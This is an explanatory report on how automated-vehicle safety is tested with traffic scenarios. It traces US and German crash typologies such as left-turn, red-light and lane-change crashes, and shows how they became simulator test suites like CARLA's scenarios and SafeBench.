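# Scenario categories in autonomous driving safety: left turns, red lights, lane changes, passing and the crashes they cover

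## What a driving scenario is and what a category of scenarios can name

An automated vehicle is a car, bus or truck that can drive on at least some roads without a person at the controls. Developers have to show that it can handle dangerous traffic situations, such as a car ahead braking hard or a truck pulling out of a side road. They write each situation down as a scenario, collect the scenarios in libraries and run the vehicle through them in simulation or on a test track. Regulators increasingly ask for the results. In June 2026, governments agreed on a UN regulation that requires manufacturers to prove their automated driving systems through simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force. According to a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying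 treaty object within six months.

### The basic terms

A scenario describes how a traffic situation unfolds over time. It covers the road, the weather and light, the road users, and what each of them does between the first and last relevant moments. In *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020), de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions and found that engineers used the word for both exact numerical descriptions and loose verbal ones. They kept "scenario" for the exact kind and proposed "scenario category" for the verbal kind. Many engineers call both scenarios.

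In ASAM's *Terms and definitions*, part of a widely used standard for describing scenarios to simulators, the ego vehicle is the vehicle under test. US government engineers call it the "subject vehicle". A scenario becomes a test case when someone adds pass/fail criteria, a distinction that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from an international standard.

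An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task, within set limits. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, that task includes steering, speed control, watching the surroundings, responding to events and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), now names the decision to overtake or change lanes as part of the task. Driver assistance does only part of this task, and a human has to supervise it. For example, adaptive cruise control is meant to hold a speed and following distance that the driver has selected, according to the Connected Automated Driving glossary. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets separate rules for systems that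 assist a driver's control of the car.

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions for which its developer built it. A shuttle built for a campus with a 30 km/h limit, for example, does not need to be tested on motorway merging. In *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2020) picture the domain and the available scenarios as two overlapping areas. Test cases come from the overlap, and the rest of the domain consists of situations that the vehicle may meet but that nobody has written down.

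Scenario libraries are meant to shrink that part. Engineers fill them from recordings of ordinary traffic, crash records and experts' analysis of what could go wrong. Some libraries are national. *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2024), the French transport ministry's review of such efforts, describes SafetyPool, a British database that Warwick University owns. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains how to use a scenario database for the kind of assessment that the UN working party has in mind.

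### From one sentence to thousands of tests

People who look for hazards at the start of a project describe scenarios in plain language, but a simulator needs numbers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines three levels of detail for getting from one to the other, which engineers still use.

A functional scenario describes a situation in a sentence, such as "the ego vehicle follows a car, and the car brakes." A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range, sometimes with a probability distribution. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and only concrete scenarios can be run as tests. *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements* (Rao, Deosthale and colleagues, 2021), written for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, suggests parameter ranges for the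 braking car. The table gives four of them, with a step size added here to show how the number of concrete scenarios grows.

| Parameter | Suggested range | Illustrative step | Values tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car ahead | 0 to 80 mph | 10 mph, starting at 10 | 8 |
| Braking of the car ahead | 0 to 1.5 g | 0.1 g, starting at 0.1 | 15 |
| Gap when braking begins | 1 to 100 m | 10 m, starting at 10 | 10 |
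| Road friction | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

If the ego vehicle starts at the same speed as the car ahead, these steps give 8 × 15 × 10 × 10 = 12,000 concrete scenarios. Many are physically impossible, such as a 1.5 g stop on ice (friction around 0.1), because a car on ordinary tyres cannot brake much harder than the road's friction allows. For reasons like this, Menzel and colleagues let a logical scenario include conditions that link its parameters. Requiring that braking in g not exceed the friction value leaves 4,400 scenarios. Halving every step raises that to about 54,000, and the count still leaves out curves, slopes, rain, darkness and other traffic, all of which Rao and colleagues list as further parameters.

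NHTSA's procedure for automatic emergency braking picks a single point from this space for a car that slows down, with both vehicles travelling at 35 mph and the one in front braking at 0.3 g when the gap is 13.8 m. The European Commission requires an automated driving system to avoid hitting a car ahead however hard that car brakes, unless another vehicle has just cut in. No finite set of runs can check every case under such a rule, so someone has to choose which cases to test. DGITM suggests that manufacturers identify the most severe cases in each family, because a system that copes with those will cope with milder ones. That reasoning is sound for stopping distances, which grow with speed and shrink with friction. It is less reliable for software that recognises objects, which may fail at an unremarkable middle distance.

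*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of "concrete" scenario, those that fix whole trajectories and those that fix only attributes. A test of an automated vehicle has to leave the ego vehicle's trajectory open, because engineers run the test to find out what that trajectory will be.

Engineers compare how urgent these cases are using time to collision, the time left before two road users collide if neither changes speed. When one vehicle follows another, the European Commission's formula is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the ego vehicle is 20 m behind a car and moving 10 m/s faster, the time to collision is 2 seconds. When paths cross at a right angle, the formula is the ego vehicle's distance from the other road user's line of travel divided by the ego vehicle's speed.

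The time-to-collision formula assumes constant speeds, so it overestimates the time left when the car ahead keeps braking. In NHTSA's test, both cars start at 35 mph, less than 14 m apart. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite. One second after the car ahead begins to brake, the formula gives about 4.2 seconds, but an ego vehicle that did nothing would hit that car in 2.1 seconds.

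### Why miles alone are not enough

Makers of driver assistance can show that a system is safe by driving it for many test kilometres. Menzel and colleagues argue that this would cost too much for higher levels of automation, and a simple calculation supports their argument. The European Commission gives an indicative target for new automated driving systems of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). To show with 95% confidence that a system does at least that well, a developer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, because a system exactly at the target would have a 5% chance of going that long without one. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to cover those hours. A major software change during that time would make it uncertain again whether the system meets the target.

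Minor collisions are more common than deaths, so a developer needs far fewer miles to learn about them. The worst events are rare enough that waiting for them on the road is a problem. Scenario tests remove the wait, because engineers can present a rare situation as often as they like and repeat it for each new version of the software.

But they lose any idea of how often the situation occurs. TNO (2024), a Dutch research institute that maintains the StreetWise scenario database, describes risk as depending on how frequent a scenario is and how severe the outcome is if the vehicle mishandles it. A simulator can help with severity, but the frequency has to come from records of real driving, so developers need the miles as well.

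### Geometry, action, violation and cause

One braking car can give rise to thousands of concrete scenarios, too many to discuss one by one, so engineers sort them into categories. De Gelder and Op den Camp, who give "lead vehicle braking" as an example, build categories from tags that describe what the ego vehicle and others are doing, the road layout, the traffic light, the weather and the lighting. The tags form trees, with "left" and "right" under "turning", so a category can be as broad or as narrow as a test requires. A scenario can fit several categories, whereas the US pre-crash typology, which sorts crashes by what happened just before them, allows each crash only one type.

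Categories also differ in the kind of fact they record. Some name a geometry, such as two crossing paths, which an analyst can determine from the vehicles' positions and directions without knowing who was at fault. Lara, Skvarce and colleagues, in *Harmonized Pre-Crash Scenarios for Reaching Global Vision Zero*, favour geometric categories for designing safety systems because a vehicle's sensors mainly supply positions and directions of movement. Other categories name an action, such as a lane change. The European research project Hi-Drive (2023) defines many of its driving scenarios this way, by the main task of the moment, though an outside event, such as an obstacle in the lane, can also define one.

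A category can also name a broken rule. To classify a crash as "running a red light", an analyst needs to know what colour the signal was, which the wreckage may not show. The rule itself is clear, however. DGITM contrasts such binary rules with "fuzzy" ones, such as how to merge from a road without priority, where reasonable people may disagree about whether a driver broke the rule. Lastly, a category can name a cause, such as a loss of control or a failed brake, which requires the analyst to explain the crash as well as describe it.

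All four can be true of a single crash. Suppose a driver approaches a junction in the rain and changes lanes to get round a queue. The light is red, and the driver brakes, skids over the stop line and hits a car coming from the right. A crash table could correctly list this under crossing paths, lane changes, running a red light or loss of control.

The lists in use mix the four. Rao and colleagues reproduce a version of the US typology with 36 types. It includes "vehicle failure" and "control loss" alongside "vehicles changing lanes" and "straight crossing path", but has no type for running a red light. To count red-light crashes, one would have to separate them from crashes at junctions without lights, which fall under the same types. SafeBench, a benchmark that tests driving software in simulation, has one category for red lights and another for lane changes. So a percentage for "lane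 change" or "red light" means little unless the reader knows what else was on the list and which label was used when several applied.

### Hazards met and failures committed

The name of a category often doesn't specify which vehicle's behaviour it describes. "Red-light running" can refer to a hazard, where another car crosses on red in front of the ego vehicle, which has to notice the car and get out of its way. It can also refer to a failure, where the ego vehicle itself crosses on red. Avoiding that failure takes different abilities, since the ego vehicle has to read a signal and obey it. "Lane change" is ambiguous in the same way, because either the ego vehicle or another vehicle may be the one that moves over.

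Crash data show that a crash's category can depend on which vehicle is treated as the ego vehicle. Lara and colleagues sorted the same collisions between cars and motorcycles in Germany, the United States, China and Japan twice, first with the car as ego vehicle and then with the motorcycle. Crossing paths ranked first both times, but the second category was turns across the far side of the road from the car's viewpoint and oncoming vehicles from the motorcycle's.

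"Failure" also has a narrower legal sense. For the European Commission, it means that a component or system stops doing its job because of a fault, and "failure scenarios" are tests of what happens then. GRVA's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, from the UN working party on automated vehicles, likewise separates failure situations from nominal and critical ones. The wider everyday sense, that the ego vehicle drove badly for whatever reason, is more useful for sorting crashes because a car can drive through a red light with every component working.

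Rao and colleagues left loss of control out of their chosen scenarios because test designers can stage hazards but not the ego vehicle's own mistakes. To produce a skid on purpose, they would have had to dictate the steering, and the test would then have shown only that the automated driving system follows commands. A skid can still result from a staged hazard. In their example of a rear-end scenario, the ego vehicle meets a stopped car on a wet bend, loses control through its own driving and leaves the road. They add that a set of tests without any skids is informative but does not prove the vehicle safe.

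The same difficulty affects the braking car. NHTSA wrote its 13.8 m test for emergency braking in cars with human drivers, and a test driver can hold that gap. An automated driving system chooses its own following distance. At 35 mph, 13.8 m is less than a second's travel, and a cautious system might never get close enough to trigger the braking of the car ahead. If the system does follow at that distance, it has arguably made a mistake before the car ahead brakes.

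## How crash researchers sort crashes by what happened just before them

A crash in which a driver changes lanes, skids through a red light and hits a crossing car fits four headings. To count such crashes consistently, researchers have to choose the same single heading every time. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007), of the US transport department's Volpe Center, set out a scheme for doing this in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*. They merged two older lists into 37 pre-crash scenarios. Each scenario describes how the vehicles were moving just before a crash and the critical event, meaning the circumstance that made the crash imminent.

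The scheme was meant for developers of collision warnings, automatic braking and similar systems. They need to know how many crashes their systems could prevent, and double counting inflates the total. Suppose two systems each prevent 10% of all crashes. A car with both will avoid about 20% if they prevent different crashes, but only about 10% if they prevent the same ones. Adding the two figures in the second case would count every prevented crash twice. When each crash appears on a list exactly once, a developer can check whether two systems target the same entries.

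### General Motors' 44 crashes and the government's 65 scenarios

General Motors wrote one of the two older lists in the 1990s. Each of its 44 entries describes how a crash unfolds. In "Stutter Stop", a driver waiting at a crossroads starts to go, then changes their mind and stops, and the driver behind, who has been watching the cross traffic, runs into the back of the car. In "Wave to Go", a driver leaves a gap and waves another car out of a driveway, and a third driver, unaware of this, hits that car in the side. The engineers began with 100 scenarios, each representing about 1% of the national crash problem, and merged similar ones. They reserved number 101 for crashes that a new safety technology might cause.

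The stories include causes, which helps engineers because a drowsy driver needs a different remedy from one who misjudged a gap. But including causes also made the list hard to keep up to date. General Motors took its frequencies from the 1991 General Estimates System (GES) and from samples of police reports in Michigan and North Carolina. According to NHTSA, the GES collects data on a sample of all police-reported crashes. It has no code for a driver's foot missing the brake pedal, so researchers could not update the count of "Pedal Miss" crashes from the GES alone. Najm and colleagues list the work needed to repeat the analysis on recent data as one of the typology's shortcomings.

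Government researchers built their list of scenarios mainly from what the crash databases already coded. They divided each of ten broad crash types, such as rear-end and crossing paths, by what the vehicles were doing, which gave 65 scenarios. In one of these, left turn across path from the opposite direction (LTAP/OD), a vehicle turns left across the path of an oncoming one.

Anyone with a newer edition of the database could count these scenarios again. The researchers analysed only crashes with one or two vehicles, because the codes did not clearly show which type a crash with more vehicles belonged to. In 2004, crashes with three or more vehicles made up about 7% of crashes involving a light vehicle (a car, SUV, van or light pickup). They injured about twice as many people per crash as two-vehicle crashes did.

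The merged typology covers crashes with any number of vehicles. It also fills gaps in General Motors' list. Eleven of the 37 scenarios, which account for about 10% of crashes, match none of the 44 stories. The largest of the eleven is a car running into a slower one travelling at a steady speed. But the merged typology drops most of General Motors' causes. "Pedal Miss" became part of "lead vehicle stopped", and "Drowsy" became part of "road edge departure".

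### From a police report to one of 37 types

For each crash in the GES sample, coders turn the police report into numbers. Three of the variables do most of the sorting.

The accident type is a code for the crash's basic configuration. Codes 20 to 43 are for rear-end crashes, 68 and 69 for a left-turning vehicle and an oncoming one, and 86 to 91 for vehicles on straight crossing paths. The movement before the critical event is what a vehicle was doing before its driver realised something was wrong, or just before impact if the driver never reacted. Half of the light vehicles in the 2004 crashes were going straight, 14% were stopped in a traffic lane and 10% were turning left. The critical event might be a burst tyre, a skid, a deer in the road or another vehicle coming into the lane.

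When one car hits another from behind at a red light, the accident type is one of the rear-end codes. The crash counts as "lead vehicle stopped" if the car in front was already stopped, or "lead vehicle decelerating" if it was still slowing down.

The difference between the "stopped" and "decelerating" types is small. Najm and colleagues point out that in about half of the "stopped" crashes, the car in front had only just braked to a halt. Counting those crashes as "decelerating" would raise that type from 428,000 crashes to about 915,000 and lower "stopped" from 975,000 to about 490,000.

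Many crashes fit more than one type, so the order of sorting matters. Najm and colleagues wrote 46 coding rules and applied them in sequence, removing the crashes that matched each rule before applying the next.

The sequence starts with cars that had no driver in them and vehicle failures. Control loss comes next, followed by running a red light, running a stop sign, leaving the road, and collisions with animals, pedestrians and cyclists. Reversing, lane changes and other conflicts between vehicles going the same way follow, then conflicts with oncoming traffic and rear-end crashes. Left turns across oncoming traffic, right turns at signals and most crashes at junctions without signals are numbers 28 to 32 in the sequence. Leftover crashes such as rollovers and hit-and-runs go into "other", which reduces the 46 rules to 37 types. Since each crash is counted only once, the shares add up to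 100%.

The crash in which the driver skidded through the red light counts as "control loss with prior vehicle action", because the control-loss rules (3 and 4) come before the red-light rule (5) and the driver was changing lanes or braking beforehand. About 103,000 crashes were of this type in 2004. Some 14% of the light vehicles that lost control in them were changing lanes, but the lane-change total includes none of these crashes.

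Najm and colleagues put control loss and traffic violations near the top of their classification because crashes with different geometries can have the same remedy. A driver who goes too fast and loses control may run off the road, hit the car in front or sideswipe a car in the next lane. The remedy in each case is a system that detects the excessive speed or the start of the skid.

That makes sense for a system inside the skidding car, but it is less helpful for designing the other car. If a car skids toward a vehicle in the next lane, what that vehicle can do depends on the direction and the time left, regardless of why the first driver lost control. An automated vehicle may be in either position, so its developers need to know both the cause and the geometry, and a list that gives each crash a single label supplies only one of them.

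To check that real reports fit the scheme, the researchers read 236 police reports from Massachusetts and assigned each to a category by hand. Forty (17%) went to "lead vehicle stopped", close to its national share. Twelve went to "other", most of them hit-and-runs. Control loss with prior action made up 7%, about four times its national share, but the reports ran from September to March and included a snowy winter. Nearly every report fit the typology, though the exercise does not show whether a second reader would have chosen the same categories.

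### A red light and a left turn

If a driver turning left at traffic lights is hit by an oncoming driver who runs the red light, the crash is LTAP/OD by geometry. General Motors had a very similar scenario, "Run Red Into Left Turner", in which the oncoming driver speeds up in the hope of making the light. Najm and colleagues place that scenario under "running red light" in their typology because rule 5, which covers the violation, comes before rule 28, which covers left turns at signals.

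But a coder cannot apply rule 5 without evidence of a violation, and the rule accepts two kinds.

The first rule uses the geometry of the crash. At a traffic signal, a crash counts as red-light running if the vehicles were on straight crossing paths, or if one turned left into the path of traffic from the side, even if nobody knows who had the green. This is reasonable, because working signals don't give green to both streets at once, so somebody must have gone through on red. The rule leaves out right turns, presumably because drivers in most of the United States may turn right on red after stopping.

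In the left-turn example, the cars' paths don't show whether the oncoming driver ran the light, because at many junctions oncoming and left-turning traffic have green together. Most crashes between them happen because the turning driver misjudges a gap or doesn't see the other car. Rule 5 therefore relies on the second kind of evidence, a police charge. It removes the crash from the sequence if the police charged the oncoming driver with running the light. If they charged nobody, the crash continues down to rule 28, which classifies it as a left-turn crash.

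| What the police report contains | Rule that applies | Type in the typology |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, left turn across oncoming traffic, a driver charged with running the light | 5 | Running red light |
| Signal, left turn across oncoming traffic, no such charge | 28 | LTAP/OD at signalised junction |
| Signal, straight crossing paths, with or without a charge | 5 | Running red light |
| The oncoming driver skidded through the red light | 3 or 4 | Control loss |

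The 2004 totals were 254,000 crashes for running a red light and 220,000 for LTAP/OD at signals. Both undercount the crashes their names suggest. The left-turn total leaves out every turning car hit by a driver whom the police charged with running the light. The red-light total leaves out drivers who ran the light into a turning car without being charged, as well as those who skidded through. The published figures don't show how many crashes each total leaves out. If police charged drivers more readily, the red-light total would rise and the left-turn total would fall, even if the crashes themselves stayed the same.

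Using a different list can have a similar effect. The list that Rao and colleagues reproduced has no red-light type, so this crash would have to count as a left turn under that list.

### Counting crashes and counting harm

Police reported about 6.17 million crashes in the United States in 2004, and 5.94 million of them involved at least one light vehicle. Najm and colleagues ranked their crash types by how many of these crashes each one covered and by two measures of harm.

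The first measure is direct economic cost, which includes medical care, lost work, property damage, legal costs and traffic delays, but not pain or grief. The second is functional years lost, which adds the years of life lost to death and the years of capacity that survivors lose to injury. A death counts as 42.7 years, a critical injury as 33.1, a serious one as 6.5 and a minor one as 0.07. The two measures can rank outcomes differently. A critical injury costs more than a death (about $1.1 million compared with $977,000) but takes away fewer functional years.

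The table lists 13 of the 37 types, with ranks in brackets. The last column is calculated by dividing the figures before it. "Non-signalised" means without traffic lights, so it includes junctions with stop signs.

| Pre-crash scenario | Crashes in 2004 | Direct cost, $ billion | Functional years lost | Years lost per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 975,000 (1) | 15.4 (2) | 240,000 (3) | 250 |
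| Control loss, no prior action | 529,000 (2) | 15.8 (1) | 478,000 (1) | 900 |
| Turning at non-signalised junction | 435,000 (3) | 7.3 (4) | 138,000 (7) | 320 |
| Lead vehicle decelerating | 428,000 (4) | 6.4 (8) | 100,000 (11) | 230 |
| Changing lanes, same direction | 338,000 (5) | 4.2 (11) | 71,000 (13) | 210 |
| Road edge departure, no prior manoeuvre | 334,000 (6) | 9.0 (3) | 270,000 (2) | 810 |
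| Animal, no prior manoeuvre | 305,000 (7) | 1.6 (16) | 24,000 (24) | 80 |
| Straight crossing paths, non-signalised | 264,000 (8) | 7.3 (5) | 174,000 (5) | 660 |
| Running red light | 254,000 (9) | 6.6 (6) | 135,000 (8) | 530 |
| LTAP/OD at signalised junction | 220,000 (11) | 5.7 (9) | 121,000 (9) | 550 |
| LTAP/OD at non-signalised junction | 190,000 (13) | 5.1 (10) | 113,000 (10) | 590 |
| Oncoming vehicles, no prior manoeuvre | 124,000 (15) | 6.4 (7) | 206,000 (4) | 1,700 |
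| Pedestrian, no prior manoeuvre | 39,000 (27) | 4.0 (12) | 144,000 (6) | 3,700 |

(Najm and colleagues print road edge departure fifth and lane changes sixth, but their own counts put lane changes slightly ahead.)

Lead vehicle stopped is the most common type, with 16% of crashes, but it accounts for only 9% of the functional years lost. Control loss without prior action accounts for 9% of crashes and 17% of the years lost. People involved in these control-loss crashes were about 35 times as likely to die as people involved in collisions with a stopped lead vehicle. The typology's five rear-end types together make up 29% of all crashes but account for fewer lost functional years than this one control-loss type.

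The types with few crashes change rank the most when types are ranked by years lost instead of number of crashes. Crashes in the "oncoming vehicles" row, which typically begin when a car drifts over the centre line of a fast rural road, are 2% of the total. They rank fifteenth by number but fourth by years lost. Collisions with pedestrians by drivers who were not turning or otherwise manoeuvring rise from 27th to sixth, while collisions with animals fall from seventh to 24th. A developer who chose test scenarios by crash count alone would therefore test animal collisions far more than these pedestrian collisions.

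Ranks also depend on how narrowly the researchers define each type. They split left turns across oncoming traffic by whether the junction had a signal. Together, these turns account for about 410,000 crashes, or 6.9%, which would rank fifth by number. They would rank fourth by years lost, with 234,000, close to the total for collisions with a stopped car.

The harm figures are also less certain than the crash counts because they depend on converting police injury grades to a medical scale. Police officers grade injuries at the roadside, without a medical examination, on a rough scale that runs from "killed" through "incapacitating" to "no apparent injury". The researchers converted these grades using proportions from 1982–1986 data, in which 49% of the injuries that police called incapacitating were minor, 28% were moderate, and only about 21% were serious or worse. On average, an injury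 graded incapacitating counts as about 2.5 functional years lost, so one death counts as much as 17 such injuries.

Deaths make up roughly 40% of functional years lost, but the GES measures them least well because it is a sample and includes only some fatal crashes. NHTSA recommends a separate database for deaths, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), which records every fatal crash. Najm and colleagues could not use it because at the time it lacked two variables they needed, accident type and critical event.

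### The 2019 revision and the German catalogue

FARS gained the accident-type variable after 2010, according to Lara and colleagues. Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data*, could then use both FARS, for fatal crashes, and the GES, for police-reported crashes in general. They defined a new set of 36 scenarios in nine groups: control loss, road departure, animal, pedestrian, cyclist, lane change, opposite direction, rear-end and crossing paths. In an average year, these groups accounted for 24,534 fatal crashes (94%) and about 5.02 million police-reported crashes (89%).

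The nine groups cover 89% of crashes, while the 2007 typology covered 99.4% without counting its "other" category. Much of the difference is probably due to the nine groups leaving out crash types that the 2007 typology listed separately: reversing into another vehicle, hitting an object, swerving to avoid something, vehicle failure and incidents without a collision, such as a fire. Together with "other", these types made up about 7% of crashes in 2004.

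Researchers have also applied the method to more than light vehicles. The Volpe Center's *To Reduce Fatal Motorcycle Crashes, First Understand How They Happen* describes how its team sorted more than 507,000 motorcycle crashes from a five-year period into 36 possible pre-crash scenarios. About one in 22 of those crashes was fatal.

German crash researchers use a much more detailed catalogue of almost 300 accident types. Each type has a small drawing of the first conflict between two road users, regardless of what happened afterwards or who else became involved. A coder also enters which of the two caused the conflict, except when one is a pedestrian, who always goes in the second position regardless of fault. The catalogue therefore records geometry and responsibility separately, whereas in the 2007 typology a single label has to reflect one or the other. In the left-turn example, a German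 coder could presumably keep the turn and enter the driver who ran the red light as the one who caused the conflict.

A list of 300 types is too detailed for an overview. FARS has a similar problem, with 92 accident types for motor vehicles, 56 for pedestrians and 78 for cyclists. Lara and colleagues reduced the German, American, Chinese and Japanese codes to a common list of 22 scenarios. Their automatic mapping placed 75% of crash participants in the German database and 70% in FARS. The rest had codes such as "specifics unknown", or lacked information that the common list requires. FARS doesn't record who caused a conflict, so when it was unclear whether a driver or a pedestrian had, the researchers assumed it was the driver. Comparisons between countries based on this list therefore leave out a quarter or more of the participants in most of the databases, and those left out may differ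 from the rest.

### A conflict typology for automated driving

Government researchers have used pre-crash scenarios to estimate how many crashes automated vehicles could address. In *Preliminary Estimates of Target Crash Populations for Concept Automated Vehicle Functions*, Yanagisawa, Najm and Rau combined the scenario with the crash location, driving conditions, travel speed and driver's condition. They needed this information because an automated function may work only on some roads or at some speeds.

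Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, took the idea of layers further in *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*. The paper proposes one typology of conflicts for both human drivers and automated driving systems. Conflicts include crashes, but also near misses where somebody had to brake or swerve or two road users came dangerously close. Near misses are useful because test fleets and instrumented cars drive too little to have many serious crashes.

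Every conflict in this typology has exactly two partners, though one of them may be a tree or the ground. A pile-up becomes a chain of conflicts between pairs, which gets round the difficulty that led the government's researchers to leave out crashes with three or more vehicles. Analysts then describe each conflict in five layers:

1. The conflict partners, for example a light vehicle and a cyclist.
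2. The conflict group, a broad description such as "front-to-rear" or "intersection cross traffic".
3. The perspective of each partner, such as the turning vehicle or the oncoming one in an LTAP/OD conflict.
4. The role of each partner, as initiator or responder.
5. The contributing factors.

Here the left-turn example belongs to the group "intersection cross traffic", with the turning car and the oncoming car as its two perspectives. The oncoming driver is the initiator, and running the red light is a contributing factor. An analyst can count the crash among left turns, red-light violations or in the overlap between them, without needing an elimination order.

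The typology still sorts some crashes by cause first and geometry second. It puts a skid into crossing traffic, for example, with other conflicts that follow a loss of control, an evasive swerve or an earlier collision. It then divides these conflicts into three groups, by whether the vehicles were travelling in the same, opposite or crossing directions.

The initiator is the road user who first does something surprising that the other has to respond to. The initiator may not be the one legally at fault. If a driver brakes hard for a child and a tailgater hits the car, the braking driver is the initiator, although the law would normally put all the blame on the tailgater. Kusano and colleagues define surprise by what an observer would expect from a statistical model of the surrounding traffic, not by whether the people involved felt surprised.

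This layer is valuable for automated vehicles because it separates hazards that the ego vehicle encountered from those it created. But outsiders would find it the hardest layer to check, because the classification depends on the traffic model, and a company that labels conflicts involving its own vehicles has an interest in the result. A police code for "turning left" is cruder, but anyone with the report can verify it.

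The extra layers also leave fewer cases in each category. Kusano and colleagues don't print the full set of perspectives because there are too many and the list keeps growing. If an analyst divides a few hundred conflicts by five layers, most combinations will have one case or none. The US typology has fewer types, so analysts can report on each of them every year.

### What police reports leave out

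The US typologies include only crashes that the police recorded. Drivers are least likely to call the police after a minor bump, so low-speed types such as reversing are probably the most undercounted. The harm rankings should be less affected, since crashes with deaths or serious injuries rarely go unreported. The counts are also not adjusted for how often drivers make each manoeuvre, so the figure of 410,000 crashes involving a left turn across oncoming traffic does not measure how risky each such turn is.

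Police reports are also a poor guide to what drivers were doing and thinking. For 42% of light-vehicle drivers in the 2004 data, the coders could not tell whether the driver had been distracted, and for 65% they could not tell what the driver did to avoid the crash. Among drivers who ran red lights, 32% were inattentive, and the coders could not tell for another 31%. Few drivers will tell an officer that they were looking at a phone, and Kusano and colleagues say police reports probably understate distraction.

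The label "running red light" shows what the driver did, but not whether the driver missed the signal, misjudged the yellow or decided to take a chance. NHTSA acknowledged that it needed more data on the causes of crashes. In 2005 Congress authorised it to run a national survey that collected information at the scene, and NHTSA focused the survey on the events leading up to crashes of light passenger vehicles.

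Knowing more about why humans crash would still be only a partial guide to automated driving. Kusano and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that brakes too late. A human driver may have been texting or drunk, while an automated driving system may have failed to recognise the object ahead. Both crashes would get the same rear-end collision code.

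## How crash types became lists of test scenarios

Najm and colleagues wrote their typology for developers of crash-avoidance systems. Others, including NHTSA, later used it as a source of tests for software that does all the driving. According to DGITM, NHTSA's 2018 work on "testable cases" turned the 2007 analysis into about 50 functional scenarios but did not specify how to stage or score them.

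The best-known test scenarios based on the NHTSA typology run on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its developers keep a public leaderboard for research teams' software, which has to drive set routes and handle difficult traffic situations along the way. The developers say these situations follow the typology.

A crash type does not specify the ego vehicle, the one the software drives, so a test designer has to choose it before running a simulation. An analyst can count LTAP/OD crashes without making this choice, but the designer has to decide whether the software will drive the turning car or the oncoming one. The designer also needs a pass criterion, which a list of crashes does not include.

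For *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021), Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues wrote a library of test scripts from the NHTSA list and ran seven of them. They used Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes. They wrote two scripts for LTAP/OD, one in which the ego vehicle drives straight and an oncoming car turns across its path, and one in which the ego vehicle makes the turn. For overtaking, the ego vehicle passes a car in one script and a car passes the ego vehicle in another.

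Their pass criterion was that the centre of the ego vehicle stay at least 5 m from the centre of any other vehicle. At a junction, a smaller distance roughly means a collision or a near miss. The criterion seems too strict for overtaking, because two cars side by side in 3.5 m lanes have their centres about 3.5 m apart, so ordinary overtaking would fail.

Some of CARLA's own scenarios are only partly converted from crash types into tests. In one entry in CARLA's *List of Supported Scenarios*, a vehicle passes another and meets oncoming traffic in the countryside, by day, in clear weather and at a "non-junction". This is worded like a crash record, although a simulator can supply any weather, and the entry does not specify whether the passing vehicle is the ego vehicle. The leaderboard's list, CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios*, defines the ego vehicle's role in every entry.

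### From one cyclist to eight categories

In *Learning to Collide*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a program to make a single CARLA scenario as dangerous as possible. In the scenario, the ego vehicle turns at a junction and meets a cyclist. The program chooses the cyclist's starting point (two coordinates), the direction the cyclist faces, and how near the ego vehicle gets before the cyclist sets off. Its reward rises as the distance between the vehicle and the cyclist shrinks, with a bonus of 10 for a collision. They subtract 20 if the cyclist starts too close to the planned route, because the program could otherwise earn the bonus easily by putting the cyclist in the vehicle's way from the start.

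In Menzel and colleagues' terms, the crash type has become a functional scenario, the four numbers make it a logical scenario, and the program searches for the worst concrete scenarios. The search doesn't use crash statistics. Ding and colleagues themselves warn that searching for the worst case can turn up situations that would almost never occur on a road.

In *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) increased the number of scenarios from one to eight, which they describe as the most representative and challenging of NHTSA's pre-crash scenarios. This report adds the last column of the table, which gives the nearest type in the 2007 typology.

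| SafeBench category | Definition | Nearest NHTSA type |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Obstacle | A cyclist or pedestrian appears unexpectedly in front of the ego vehicle, usually from behind something that blocks the view. The ego vehicle has to brake hard or steer round them. | Pedestrian or cyclist, no prior manoeuvre |
| Turning Obstacle | The ego vehicle is turning at a junction when it meets an unexpected cyclist or pedestrian. | Pedestrian or cyclist, with prior manoeuvre |
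| Lane Changing | The ego vehicle changes lanes to get past a car that is going too slowly. Another car is ahead in the next lane at normal speed, and the ego vehicle must hit neither. | Changing lanes, same direction |
| Vehicle Passing | The ego vehicle has to use the opposite lane to get round something blocking its own, and deal with oncoming traffic. | Vehicle making a manoeuvre, opposite direction |
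| Red-light Running | The ego vehicle is going straight at a junction when a crossing vehicle runs a red light. | Running red light |
| Unprotected Left-turn | The ego vehicle turns left at a junction while a vehicle comes straight on from the opposite direction. | LTAP/OD, with or without a signal |
| Right-turn | The ego vehicle turns right at a junction with a crossing vehicle in front of it. | Turning right at a signalised junction, or turning at a non-signalised one |
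| Crossing Negotiation | The ego vehicle meets a crossing vehicle at a junction without traffic lights, and the two have to sort out who goes first. | Straight crossing paths, non-signalised |

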